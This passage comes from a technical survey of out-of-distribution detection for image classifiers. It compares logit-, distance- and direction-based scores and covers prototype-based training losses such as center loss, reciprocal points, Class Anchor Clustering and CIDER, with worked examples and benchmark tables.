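The maximum logit also depends on the position of the origin. If the prototypes and the four points all move up by 3, no distance or softmax probability changes, but the maximum logit becomes 6.5 at the prototype $(2,3)$ and 36.5 at the remote point $(2,13)$. The maximum logit keeps the overall scale that the softmax removes, but without the first term, a larger scale can mean either a better match or a more remote input.

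### Why training does not supply the missing term

If the true density of class $k$ is $h(z)\,e^{f_k(z)}$, where all classes share the function $h$, then $h$ cancels and the class probabilities are again the softmax of the logits. For Gaussian classes, $h(z)$ is $C\,e^{-z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z/2}$, but a different $h$ can give the same classifier while making different feature vectors common or rare. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so even a perfectly trained final layer does not determine $h$. A distance score makes up for this by assuming a shape for the classes and fitting it to the training features.

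Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, raise this problem for the energy score. They show that logits can give exactly the right class probabilities while the energy fails to follow the density of the data. Their remedy, called GEM, puts the Mahalanobis distances into the energy formula in place of the logits:

$$s_{\text{GEM}}(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{-M_k(z)/2}$$

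If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, this score is the negative log of the density, up to a constant. It is about 0, 50, 32 and 1.3 for the four points, which ranks them in the same order as the distance to the nearest prototype. On real networks, the FPR95 of the two scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Others nevertheless describe the ordinary energy as a measure of density. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) show that it matches the negative log of a "model-implied" density, which is $e^{-E(x)}$ scaled to sum to 1 over all inputs. In the four-point example, this density would be almost nine million times higher at $(10,0)$ than at the prototype. It would keep growing farther out, so no scaling could make it sum to 1 over the whole plane. Images avoid the infinite sum because their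 pixel values have a limited range, but the implied density still may not resemble that of the training data.

The scale of the logits can still be informative. Akhavan Attar and colleagues compare two CIFAR-100 images that had almost equal top softmax probabilities, but the one the network misclassified had a much higher energy.

### Directions that the logits ignore

The logits don't reflect how unusual the point $(2,10)$ is because neither of them depends on the second feature. Real classifiers have many directions in which a feature vector can move without changing any logit. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent ones. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the space they span the null space. It describes an earlier demonstration in which researchers altered images drastically but confined the change in the features to this space. The altered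 images looked like nothing in the training data, yet the classifier remained confident.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* provides some of the best evidence that these neglected directions matter. The researchers sorted the directions in the 512-dimensional feature space of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by how much the training data vary along them. A classifier that used only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, as good as one that used all 512. Using only the other 503 reduced accuracy to 20.5%.

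For detecting house numbers, however, the top nine directions were less useful than the other 503. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean had an AUROC of 0.881 with the top nine, 0.941 with the other 503, and 0.939 with all of them. When the researchers ignored the classes and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all training features, the AUROC was again 0.939. So in this test, the distance worked almost entirely through information that has little to do with telling the classes apart.

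This is unlikely to hold for every kind of unfamiliar input. Wang and colleagues found that scores without class information did worse on photos of plants and animals, where they think detection depends on subtle differences between similar classes. Their own score, ViM, therefore combines both kinds of information. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and takes the length of whatever part of $z$ lies outside them, written $z^\perp$ here:

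$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha\,\|z^\perp\| + E(x)$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the first term to be as large as the maximum logit, on average over the training data. Like the Mahalanobis distance, the formula adds a term that doesn't depend on the classes to a score from the logits. In the four-point example, if ViM keeps only the horizontal direction, $\alpha$ is about 2.5. The score is then −2 at the prototype, about 23 at $(2,10)$ and −18 at $(10,0)$. ViM gives a high score to $(2,10)$, which is far off in a neglected direction, but it still scores $(10,0)$ as the most familiar.

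The neglected part of the feature vector can also carry information about individual classes. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) removes from $z$ the part along the predicted class's weight vector, then compares the direction of the remainder with its average direction for training examples of that class. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this comparison alone had an AUROC of 0.843, slightly above the energy score's 0.820. The remainder still affects the logits of the other classes, so the classifier's output does not discard it entirely. The comparison would fail in the four-point example, where each mean is parallel to its weight vector and the remainders average to zero. Its success on real networks is one sign that their features are arranged less neatly than in the example.

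### Dividing by the distance from the mean

Liu and Qin look for the missing information in a cheaper way. Their score, fDBD, which Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, designed for systems with little time to spare, needs no covariance matrix and no class means. For an input with predicted class $y$, it starts from the distance between $z$ and the boundary at which class $k$ would tie with $y$:

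$$D_k(z) = \frac{f_y(z)-f_k(z)}{\|w_y-w_k\|}$$

With more than two classes, this is a lower bound on how far $z$ must move before the classifier picks $k$, because a third class may win at the point of the tie. fDBD divides each $D_k$ by the distance from $z$ to the mean $\bar\mu$ of all training features, and averages over the classes that the classifier did not pick:

$$r(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\frac{D_k(z)}{\|z-\bar\mu\|}, \qquad s_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = -r(z)$$

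At the prototype $(2,0)$, the boundary and the mean are both 2 units away, so the ratio $r$ is 1. At $(2,10)$, the boundary is still 2 units away but the mean is 10.2 away, so the ratio drops to about 0.2. At $(10,0)$, both are 10 units away, so the ratio is 1 again. The ratio is 0 everywhere on the boundary except at the mean, $(0,0)$, where it is undefined.

With these two classes, $r$ is the cosine of the angle between $z$ and the horizontal axis. Like cosine similarity to a class mean, the fDBD score therefore does not change when $z$ moves straight outward from the overall mean.

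Liu and Qin chose the division after grouping inputs by their distance from the mean. Both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were farther from the boundaries when they were farther from the mean, but within each group the familiar inputs were farther from the boundaries than the unfamiliar ones. On an ImageNet network, the division raised the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.921 for textures and by 1 to 3 points for three other datasets. The distance from the mean alone was close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.59. Since the network computes the logits anyway, fDBD added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds that a CIFAR-10 classifier took per image.

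The example thus separates three kinds of unfamiliar input. In principle, the scores detect them as follows:

| Position of the input | Softmax or maximum logit | fDBD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two classes, as at (0, 0) | Yes | Yes, except at the mean | Only if the classes are far enough apart |
| Far off in a direction that the logits ignore, as at (2, 10) | No | Yes | Yes |
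| Far beyond a prototype, as at (10, 0) | No | No | Yes |

### Where unfamiliar inputs land in practice

If unfamiliar images often landed at points like $(10,0)$, output-based scores would do much worse than they do. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that simple low-dimensional examples are misleading here. The easiest way to make an outlier in two dimensions is to scale up a training example, but this rarely happens with images because pixel values are bounded. A trained network also responds most strongly to the patterns that distinguish its classes. Unfamiliar images usually lack these patterns or combine them in odd ways, so their feature vectors tend to be shorter and less aligned with any class. Both differences usually lower softmax confidence.

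Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels, and the patterns it classified most confidently contained digit-like shapes. The researchers also estimated that, on ordinary image networks, the softmax's confidence far from the training features lowered detection AUROC by an average of 4.2 points compared with a density fitted to the features. They attributed a further loss of 7.4 points to unfamiliar inputs whose features overlap with those of familiar ones, which neither the softmax nor the density can separate.

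Measurements of logits fit this account. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with ImageNet as the familiar data. Familiar images had higher maximum logits than unfamiliar ones, and lower average logits for the classes that CLIP did not pick. The second difference favours softmax over energy, because high logits for other classes lower the top softmax probability but make an input look more familiar by energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also points out that these logits affect the two scores in opposite ways.

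The advantage of distance at $(10,0)$ also depends on the Gaussian assumption, which real features may not satisfy. A softmax classifier's output depends largely on the direction of the feature vector, so the features of a class may stretch outward from the origin instead of forming a compact cloud around their mean. An input at $(10,0)$ could then be an ordinary member of its class with unusually strong features. In that case, the Mahalanobis distance would wrongly flag it as unfamiliar, while the maximum logit would correctly indicate that it is familiar.

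## Which training losses pull known classes toward their prototypes?

Distance scores work best when familiar inputs lie close to their prototypes and leave most of the feature space empty. Cross-entropy does not require this, so several research groups have added a term that penalises the distance to a prototype, or replaced cross-entropy with a loss built entirely on distances.

### Why cross-entropy can leave classes spread out

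For an example of class $y$, cross-entropy equals $-\log p_y$. The logits (10, 4, 3) and (4, −2, −3) are 10.4 units apart, but softmax gives them the same probabilities, so both have a loss of 0.0034 when the first class is correct. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason cross-entropy cannot guarantee clusters.

The loss also keeps falling as a correctly classified example moves outward. If its feature vector doubles in length and the constants $b_k$ are zero, the logits (10, 4, 3) become (20, 8, 6) and the loss drops to 0.000007. Training therefore tends to stretch a class away from the origin instead of gathering it around its mean.

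Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a digit classifier with only two features so that they could plot them in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*. The ten digits formed separate groups, but each group was widely spread. *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) includes a similar plot, in which examples of different digits were sometimes closer together than examples of the same digit.

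### Center loss

Wen and colleagues kept cross-entropy and added a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and a centre $c_y$ for its class:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|z_i - c_{y_i}\|^2$$

The second term, the center loss, pulls each example toward its class center in proportion to its distance from that center, so outliers move the most. It cannot work alone, because the network could make it zero by mapping every input to the origin and putting all the centers there. Cross-entropy prevents this by keeping the classes apart.

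Ideally, each centre would be the current mean of its class, but the features change at every training step, and recomputing the means would take a pass through all the training data. Wen and colleagues instead move each centre toward the examples in the current batch:

$$c_j \leftarrow c_j + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}(z_i - c_j)}{1+n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of examples of class $j$ in the batch. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and four examples whose mean is 5 units from the centre, the centre moves 2 units toward that mean. A small $\alpha$ limits how far a few mislabelled images can move the centre.

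Center loss was designed for face recognition, where the people in the photos are usually absent from the training data. Three networks of the same design were trained on 0.7 million photos and tested on whether they could tell if two photos showed the same person. On a standard set of web photos, accuracy was 97.4% with cross-entropy alone, 99.1% with an added loss on pairs of images and 99.3% with center loss. The network trained with center loss thus separated new people from one another, but the test did not measure whether new people land far from the centres of known people, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs.

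### Cross-entropy computed from distances

Prototypical networks, from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, have no separate final layer. They are meant for classes with only a handful of labelled examples. Each training step imitates this situation:

1. Draw some of the training classes at random.
2. Draw a few examples of each, and average their feature vectors to get the prototypes $c_k$.
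3. Classify other examples of the same classes with a softmax over $-\|z-c_k\|^2$.
4. Update the network to reduce the cross-entropy of these predictions:

$$L = \|z-c_y\|^2 + \log\sum_k e^{-\|z-c_k\|^2}$$

The first term falls as an example approaches its own prototype, and the second falls as it moves away from all the prototypes. The second term can cancel the first term's pull toward tight clusters. Snell and colleagues note that $z \cdot z$ cancels here, as it does for Gaussian classes, which leaves an ordinary linear classifier.

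In the earlier example with prototypes at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, feature vectors at $(2,0)$ and $(2,10)$ therefore have the same loss, so the loss does not pull the vector at $(2,10)$ toward its prototype. Scatter in this direction does make the prototypes noisier, since each is the mean of only a few examples, so training indirectly creates some pressure to reduce the scatter.

Snell and colleagues measured accuracy on new classes, not detection. Given five photos of each of five new classes, their network was 68.2% accurate, against 60.6% for the best earlier method. Cho and Choo measured detection in *Towards Accurate Open-Set Recognition via Background-Class Regularization*, where they trained a similar classifier with learned prototypes. They used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photos in 200 classes, and treated 20 of the classes as known. The classifier assigned 78.5% of the known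 images to the right class, but distance to the nearest prototype detected the unknown ones with an AUROC of only 0.629.

Yang and colleagues had already seen the problem. In their method, convolutional prototype learning, the prototypes $m_k$ are parameters that the network learns along with everything else. They point out that cross-entropy on distances still divides up the whole feature space with flat boundaries, so they add a prototype loss:

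$$L = -\log\frac{e^{-\gamma\|z-m_y\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\gamma\|z-m_k\|^2}} + \lambda\|z-m_y\|^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how sharply the probabilities change with distance. The last term is 0 at $(2,0)$ and $100\lambda$ at $(2,10)$, so the more distant example now has a higher loss.

Yang and colleagues tested the full loss on a digit classifier that should accept new digits and reject CIFAR-10 photos. The table compares thresholds that accept about the same share of digits.

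| Network and score | Digits accepted | Photos rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax probability | 99.1% | 25.2% |
| Prototype network, probability | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Prototype network, distance | 99.2% | 99.99% |

Most of the improvement came from the training, since even the probability score did well on the prototype network. Replacing that score with the distance removed nearly all the remaining errors. The test was easy, though, because colour photos are very unlike digits.

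Their method also allows several prototypes per class, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 90.4% and 90.7% with one to five prototypes. They think a network can usually cluster even a varied class around one point.

### Reciprocal points

The feature vectors of unfamiliar images tend to be short, so many of them lie near the origin. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, argue that learned prototypes may settle in this region during training, in which case tight clusters around them would not help distinguish known classes from unfamiliar images.

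Their alternative, which Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, introduced, is to learn a point $p_k$ that stands for everything *except* class $k$. The network assigns an input to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away. With one point per class, the probability is

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma\|z-p_k\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma\|z-p_i\|^2}}$$

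If the loss were only the cross-entropy of these probabilities, the network could keep lowering it by pushing features outward. A second term therefore holds the distance near a margin $R_y$, which the network also learns:

$$L_o = \left(\|z-p_y\|^2 - R_y\right)^2$$

The first part of the loss pushes each class away from its own reciprocal point, and the second limits how far it can move. With many classes, the known ones should end up around the edge of a bounded region and the unknown ones inside it.

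An input counts as unfamiliar if it is far from none of the reciprocal points, so a large distance here means *familiar*. In the convention used for prototypes, the score is the largest distance with a minus sign:

$$s(x) = -\max_k\|z-p_k\|^2 = -z\cdot z - \max_k\left(p_k \cdot p_k - 2\,p_k \cdot z\right)$$

The bracket has the form of a logit. The distance to the nearest prototype also combines $z \cdot z$ with the maximum logit, but with a plus sign on $z \cdot z$. A long feature vector therefore increases unfamiliarity under a prototype score and reduces it under a reciprocal one. The reciprocal score suits unfamiliar inputs that land near the origin, but it would miss those that land far beyond the known classes.

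The 2021 version added the angle between $z$ and the reciprocal point to the distance, loosened the limit on how far a class can move, and trained the classifier on generated images. The generator learns to produce confusing images, which pass for real training images but have features close to the reciprocal points.

*A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes another way to keep prototypes out of the middle of the feature space. Xia and colleagues use ordinary prototypes but limit how much their distances from the centre vary, so that the prototypes stay near the edge.

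### Class Anchor Clustering

Miller and colleagues fix the prototypes before training, so the network cannot move them at all. They work with the logits instead of the feature vector. With $K$ classes, the logit vector $f$ has $K$ entries, and the anchor of class $k$ is a point on the $k$-th coordinate axis:

$$c_1 = (\alpha, 0, \dots, 0), \quad \dots, \quad c_K = (0, \dots, 0, \alpha)$$

They set $\alpha = 10$, which puts every pair of anchors 14.1 units apart. An extra layer computes the Euclidean distances $d_k = \|f - c_k\|$, and the loss has two terms:

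$$L = \underbrace{\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,d_y-d_j}\Big)}_{\text{tuplet term}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{d_y}_{\text{anchor term}}$$

The tuplet term is small when the correct anchor is much closer than all the others. It equals cross-entropy with a softmin, a softmax applied to the negative distances. The anchor term is the distance to the correct anchor, weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$.

Suppose there are three classes and an example of class 1 has logits (8, 1, 1). These logits are 2.45 from their own anchor and 12.08 from each of the others, so the tuplet term is only about 0.0001 and gives the network almost nothing more to learn from the example. The anchor term still adds 0.245 to the loss. It pulls the logits toward their anchor about 400 times as strongly as the tuplet term does, and its pull stays the same however close they get.

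After training, Miller and colleagues replace each anchor with the mean logit vector of the training examples that the network classified correctly. This corrects for classes whose examples did not end up centered exactly on their anchors, for instance because the classes look alike.

### The rejection score

For a new input, Miller and colleagues don't use the distance alone. They multiply it by one minus the softmin, and reject the input if the result exceeds a threshold for every class:

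$$s(x) = \min_k\, d_k\left(1-\frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}}\right)$$

The score was meant to be low only when the distance was short and one class was clearly favored. The next table applies the formula to four invented logit vectors, with the anchors at their original positions.

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Distance to nearest anchor | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 1) | 0.998 | 2.45 | 0.0003 |
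| (28, 21, 21) | 0.998 | 34.73 | 7.6 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0.333 | 8.25 | 5.5 |
| (30, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 20 | 0.0004 |

The second vector is the first with 20 added to every logit. Softmax gives both vectors the same probabilities, but their rejection scores differ. The rejection score also rejects (4, 4, 4), which is equally far from all three anchors.

The score can miss inputs that are far from every anchor, as the last row shows. The logits (30, 0, 0) are 20 units from the nearest anchor, yet they score almost the same as a typical familiar example, so any reasonable threshold accepts them. The other two anchors are 31.6 units away, which makes the softmin nearly 1, so the distance of 20 is multiplied by only about 0.00002. The score rises as the first logit grows, but that logit would have to exceed 60,000 for the score to match the 5.5 of (4, 4, 4).

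Along the axes, inputs farther from the centres are not generally more likely to be rejected, contrary to what Miller and colleagues write. Plain distance would rank (30, 0, 0) as more unfamiliar than (4, 4, 4). How much this weakness matters depends on where unfamiliar inputs land. If they mostly have small logits, they fall near the origin, where the score is 6.7, and the weakness rarely shows.

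### How well Class Anchor Clustering works

Miller and colleagues tested the method on six open-set tasks, with five random splits into known and unknown classes for each. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 each had six known and four unknown classes. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 had four vehicle classes from CIFAR-10 as knowns and 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100 as unknowns. TinyImageNet had 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The table gives the AUROC.

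| Task | Softmax | OpenMax | GFROR | Class Anchor Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | – | 0.991 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.935 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.928 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.926 | 0.870 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.760 |

The largest gain was on TinyImageNet, where GFROR had been the best earlier method. GFROR reconstructs each image and also learns to recognise transformations of it, which gives it a richer set of features. GFROR was clearly better on the two tasks with only four known classes. A loss that only arranges known classes cannot make up for features the network has not learned, and Miller and colleagues suggest that four classes provide too little data for their network to learn features that separate unknown inputs from known ones.

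The softmax column comes from earlier publications, and Vaze and colleagues later showed that better training makes cross-entropy a much stronger baseline. Miller and colleagues also compared the losses more directly, by measuring how much the distances to the nearest centre overlap between known and unknown inputs. They used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical distributions. Replacing cross-entropy with their loss reduced the coefficient from 0.414 to 0.324 on MNIST and from 0.984 to 0.913 on TinyImageNet, where the two distributions still overlapped heavily.

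Because of this overlap, a system that may accept very few unknown inputs must also reject many known ones. In a further test with CIFAR-10 as the known data and some CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns, Miller and colleagues set the threshold to accept 1% of the unknown images. Their classifier then accepted and correctly classified only 32.5% of the known images, compared with 23.4% for softmax. Objectosphere, which was trained with other CIFAR-100 images as examples of unknowns, reached 43.3%. When 10% of the unknown images were accepted, the figures were 73.8% for their classifier, 51.4% for softmax and 66.5% for Objectosphere.

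They also trained the same network with each term alone and with center loss, using fixed anchors every time:

| Loss | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuplet loss alone | 0.833 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| Anchor term alone | 0.888 | 0.751 | 0.804 | 0.749 |
| Center loss | 0.941 | 0.786 | 0.854 | 0.765 |
| Class Anchor Clustering | 0.942 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.772 |

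When used alone, the anchor term does not collapse as center loss would, because the anchors cannot move. Combining the two terms clearly helps. But center loss, then four years old, comes within 2 points of the new loss on every task. So most of the gain over earlier methods on TinyImageNet is not specific to Class Anchor Clustering. It could come from penalising distance in general, or from details of how Miller and colleagues trained their networks.

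Fixed centres gave higher AUROC than learned ones on all the tasks with photos of objects and animals, by an average of 2.2 points for center loss and 0.9 points for Class Anchor Clustering. On house numbers, learned centres did slightly better with Class Anchor Clustering (0.946 against 0.942). When Miller and colleagues increased the number of known TinyImageNet classes, AUROC fell faster with learned centres. With more classes, each batch contains fewer examples of each, so the centres receive a noisier signal. Training with fixed centres also took about half as many passes through the data.

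Fixed anchors put every class equally far from every other, so cats must be as far from dogs as from trucks. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the network from learning meaningful similarities.

### Training images as prototypes

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *PMAL*, neither learn prototypes nor fix them on axes. They choose actual training images, because they found that learned prototypes can drift toward blurred or partly hidden objects, and that several prototypes of one class often end up almost in the same place. Their method, prototype mining and learning, has three stages:

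1. Train two ordinary classifiers from different random starting points. In each, compute the Mahalanobis distances from every image to all the others. If an image has similar distances in both, treat it as high quality, on the reasoning that noise would have moved it differently in each network.
2. From the high-quality images of each class, pick ten that lie far apart. These are the prototypes.
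3. Train the network with cross-entropy plus a term that requires each example to be closer to the prototypes of its own class than to those of the nearest other class, by a margin of 0.5.

In the last stage, the distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the example and a weighted average of the class's ten prototypes. Prototypes more similar to the example get more weight, so training can pull a photo of an airliner toward other airliners without also having to pull it toward biplanes.

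On TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 0.831 with ten prototypes per class and 0.799 with one. Yang and colleagues had found no benefit from extra prototypes, but they measured accuracy on a simpler dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.802 without the quality check and to 0.816 without the selection for variety.

The method has a larger advantage when there are many classes. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 known classes, some with only five images, Lu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.717, against 0.552 for the best earlier method, an extended version of reciprocal points. They attribute the gap partly to rare classes having too few examples for learning a reliable prototype.

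### Adding examples of the unknown

All these losses except the 2021 version of reciprocal points use only images of known classes. Cho and Choo add background images, which belong to none of the known classes and stand in for the unknown inputs the model will see later. Their loss sets a boundary around each prototype, based on how far a Gaussian class with variance 1 in every direction would extend. With 128 features, the boundary is about 11.3 units from the prototype. One term keeps correctly classified known examples inside the boundary without requiring them to cluster tightly, and another pushes background images outside it.

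With ImageNet photos as background images, excluding the classes used in the tests, this loss raised the distance classifier's AUROC from 0.629 to 0.785 on TinyImageNet and from 0.757 to 0.948 on CIFAR-10. Without the term for known examples, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.821, so pushing the background images away produced only part of the gain.

Cevikalp, Yavuz and Saribas (2023), in *Deep Uniformly Distributed Centers on a Hypersphere for Open Set Recognition*, also use background images, but their network learns its centres on the surface of a sphere. A repulsion term spreads the centres out, while other terms pull each class toward its own centre and away from the rest. Unlike fixed anchors, these centres can reflect similarity between classes. On CIFAR-10, the cat centre was closest to the dog centre, and the car centre was closest to the truck centre.

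Only the centres lie on the sphere, and the feature vectors keep their own lengths. Cevikalp and colleagues argue that scaling the features to the sphere as well would make known and unknown inputs overlap. Other losses, such as CIDER, do scale the features this way.

The AUROCs on TinyImageNet, all with 20 known classes, show why these losses are hard to rank. The figures for the first two methods are the ones Lu and colleagues list.

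| Method | Network | Background images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal points (2020) | Small | No | 0.702 |
| Reciprocal points (2021) | Small | No | 0.782 |
| Class Anchor Clustering | Small | No | 0.760 |
| Prototype mining | Small | No | 0.818 |
| Reciprocal points (2020) | Wide ResNet | No | 0.809 |
| Prototype mining | Wide ResNet | No | 0.831 |
| Cho and Choo | Wide ResNet | Yes | 0.785 |
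| Cevikalp and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.814 |

Moving the 2020 version of reciprocal points to a larger network added 10.7 points, more than most of the differences between losses on the small network. Cevikalp and colleagues compare their score of 0.814 with 0.760 for Class Anchor Clustering, but they used a larger network and background images, so the 5.4-point gap is weak evidence about the placement of the centres.

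## What changes when prototypes are placed on a sphere?

Unlike the method of Cevikalp and colleagues, SSD+, CIDER and most of CIDER's successors scale every feature vector to length 1 during training, so the network learns only from their directions. The prototypes are then directions too, and a loss can control the angles between them.

### Only direction counts

To place a feature vector $u$ on the unit sphere, we divide it by its length, $z = u/\|u\|$. The vectors $(2,0)$ and $(10,0)$ both become $(1,0)$, while $(2,10)$ becomes approximately $(0.20, 0.98)$. If a prototype $\mu$ also has length 1, then $\|z-\mu\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\mu, z)$, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank inputs in the same order of closeness to $\mu$, as with CTM.

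Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank classes differently unless every prototype has length 1. The mean of several unit vectors is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter as the vectors spread out. Suppose two class means have lengths 0.9 and 0.5, and a unit-length input lies at 60° to both. The cosines are equal, but the squared distances are 0.91 and 0.75, so the input is closer to the mean of the more spread-out class. Methods that work on the sphere therefore rescale each mean to length 1.

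Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for a softmax to give high probabilities when there are many classes. With 100 prototypes spread as far apart as possible, an example exactly on its own prototype would get a probability of only 0.027 for its class. Dividing the cosines by a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1 raises this to 0.996.

Scaling feature vectors to unit length stops a network from lowering its loss by making them longer, and it also removes a weakness of prototypical networks. With prototypes at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, their loss was the same for feature vectors at $(2,0)$ and $(2,10)$. On the sphere, the prototypes are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and a vector with a larger second component has a smaller first component. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 0.02 for the scaled version of $(2,10)$ and practically zero for $(1,0)$, so training now moves the stray example toward its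 prototype.

The counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere is the von Mises-Fisher distribution:

$$p(z \mid k) = Z(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot z}$$

The concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly the directions cluster around $\mu_k$, and $Z(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to 1. The formula follows from restricting a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction to the sphere, where its exponent $-\|z-\mu_k\|^2/2\sigma^2$ equals $\mu_k\cdot z/\sigma^2$ minus a constant, so $\kappa = 1/\sigma^2$. If all classes are equally common and share one $\kappa$, the class probabilities are a softmax over the cosines with temperature $\tau = 1/\kappa$.

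### Supervised contrastive training

SSD+, which Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal introduced in 2021, trains on the sphere without prototypes. Its supervised contrastive loss compares images with one another. Each training step makes two randomly altered copies of every image in the batch, for instance by cropping or recolouring. For copy $i$, with $P(i)$ as the set of other copies from the same class, the loss is

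$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

The training loss is low when $z_i$ points in the same direction as the other copies from its class and away from the rest of the batch. After training, SSD+ scores new inputs by Mahalanobis distance. KNN+ is trained the same way but uses the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues.

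Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that this loss separates the classes enough to classify them but leaves too little room between them for unfamiliar inputs. They expect such inputs to lie between the known classes on the sphere, as a fox might lie between cat and dog. A larger angle between the cat and dog prototypes leaves the fox farther from both.

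Three average angles were measured on CIFAR-10. Dispersion is the angle between the prototypes of different classes. Compactness is the angle between an image and the prototype of its own class, so a smaller angle means a tighter class. Separability is how much farther unfamiliar images lie from their nearest prototype than familiar images do.

| Training | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability |
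|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive (SSD+) | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

For ten classes, the largest possible dispersion, or average angle between prototypes, is 96.4°. Contrastive training fell about 21° short of this, and CIDER, Ming and colleagues' method, reduces the shortfall by 12°. But an input exactly halfway between two prototypes would move only from about 38° to 44° away from each, so wider spacing helps less with such inputs than the average separability suggests.

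### CIDER step by step

During training, CIDER attaches a small extra network, called a projection head, which turns the features into 128 numbers. The losses apply to its output after scaling to length 1. Each step runs as follows:

1. Make two altered copies of every image in the batch and compute their unit vectors $z$.
2. Move the prototype of each copy's class $c$ toward $z$ and scale it back to length 1:
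$$\mu_c \leftarrow \text{normalise}\left(\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z\right)$$
3. Compute the compactness loss, which is cross-entropy on the cosines:
$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{z_i\cdot\mu_k/\tau}}$$
4. Compute the dispersion loss, which is high when prototypes point in similar directions:
$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau}$$
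5. Update the network to reduce $L_{\text{dis}} + 2L_{\text{comp}}$.

The dispersion loss contains only prototypes, which the network does not learn as parameters. The loss can still influence the network because step 2 has just mixed the current features into the prototypes. To push two prototypes apart, the network has to change the features of their images. Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes directly on CIFAR-10, which made the average FPR95 about 5 points worse and the results less stable.

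The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly old examples lose weight in a prototype. On CIFAR-100, 0.5 worked best. At that value, the last three copies from a class supply 88% of its prototype's weight, so the prototype is closer to a running sample of the class than to the class mean.

The von Mises-Fisher model motivates the compactness loss but does not describe the trained features. A temperature of 0.1 corresponds to $\kappa = 10$, which in 128 dimensions gives a distribution so broad that a typical example would lie about 85° from its prototype. The measured angle on CIFAR-10 is 21°. This mismatch does not harm training, because the loss depends only on how the classes compare with one another, but it does mean that $e^{\kappa\mu_k\cdot z}$ does not describe the density of the data.

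CIDER trains with prototypes but does not score with them by default. It uses the nearest-neighbour score, with $k = 300$ for CIFAR-100.

### What CIDER gained

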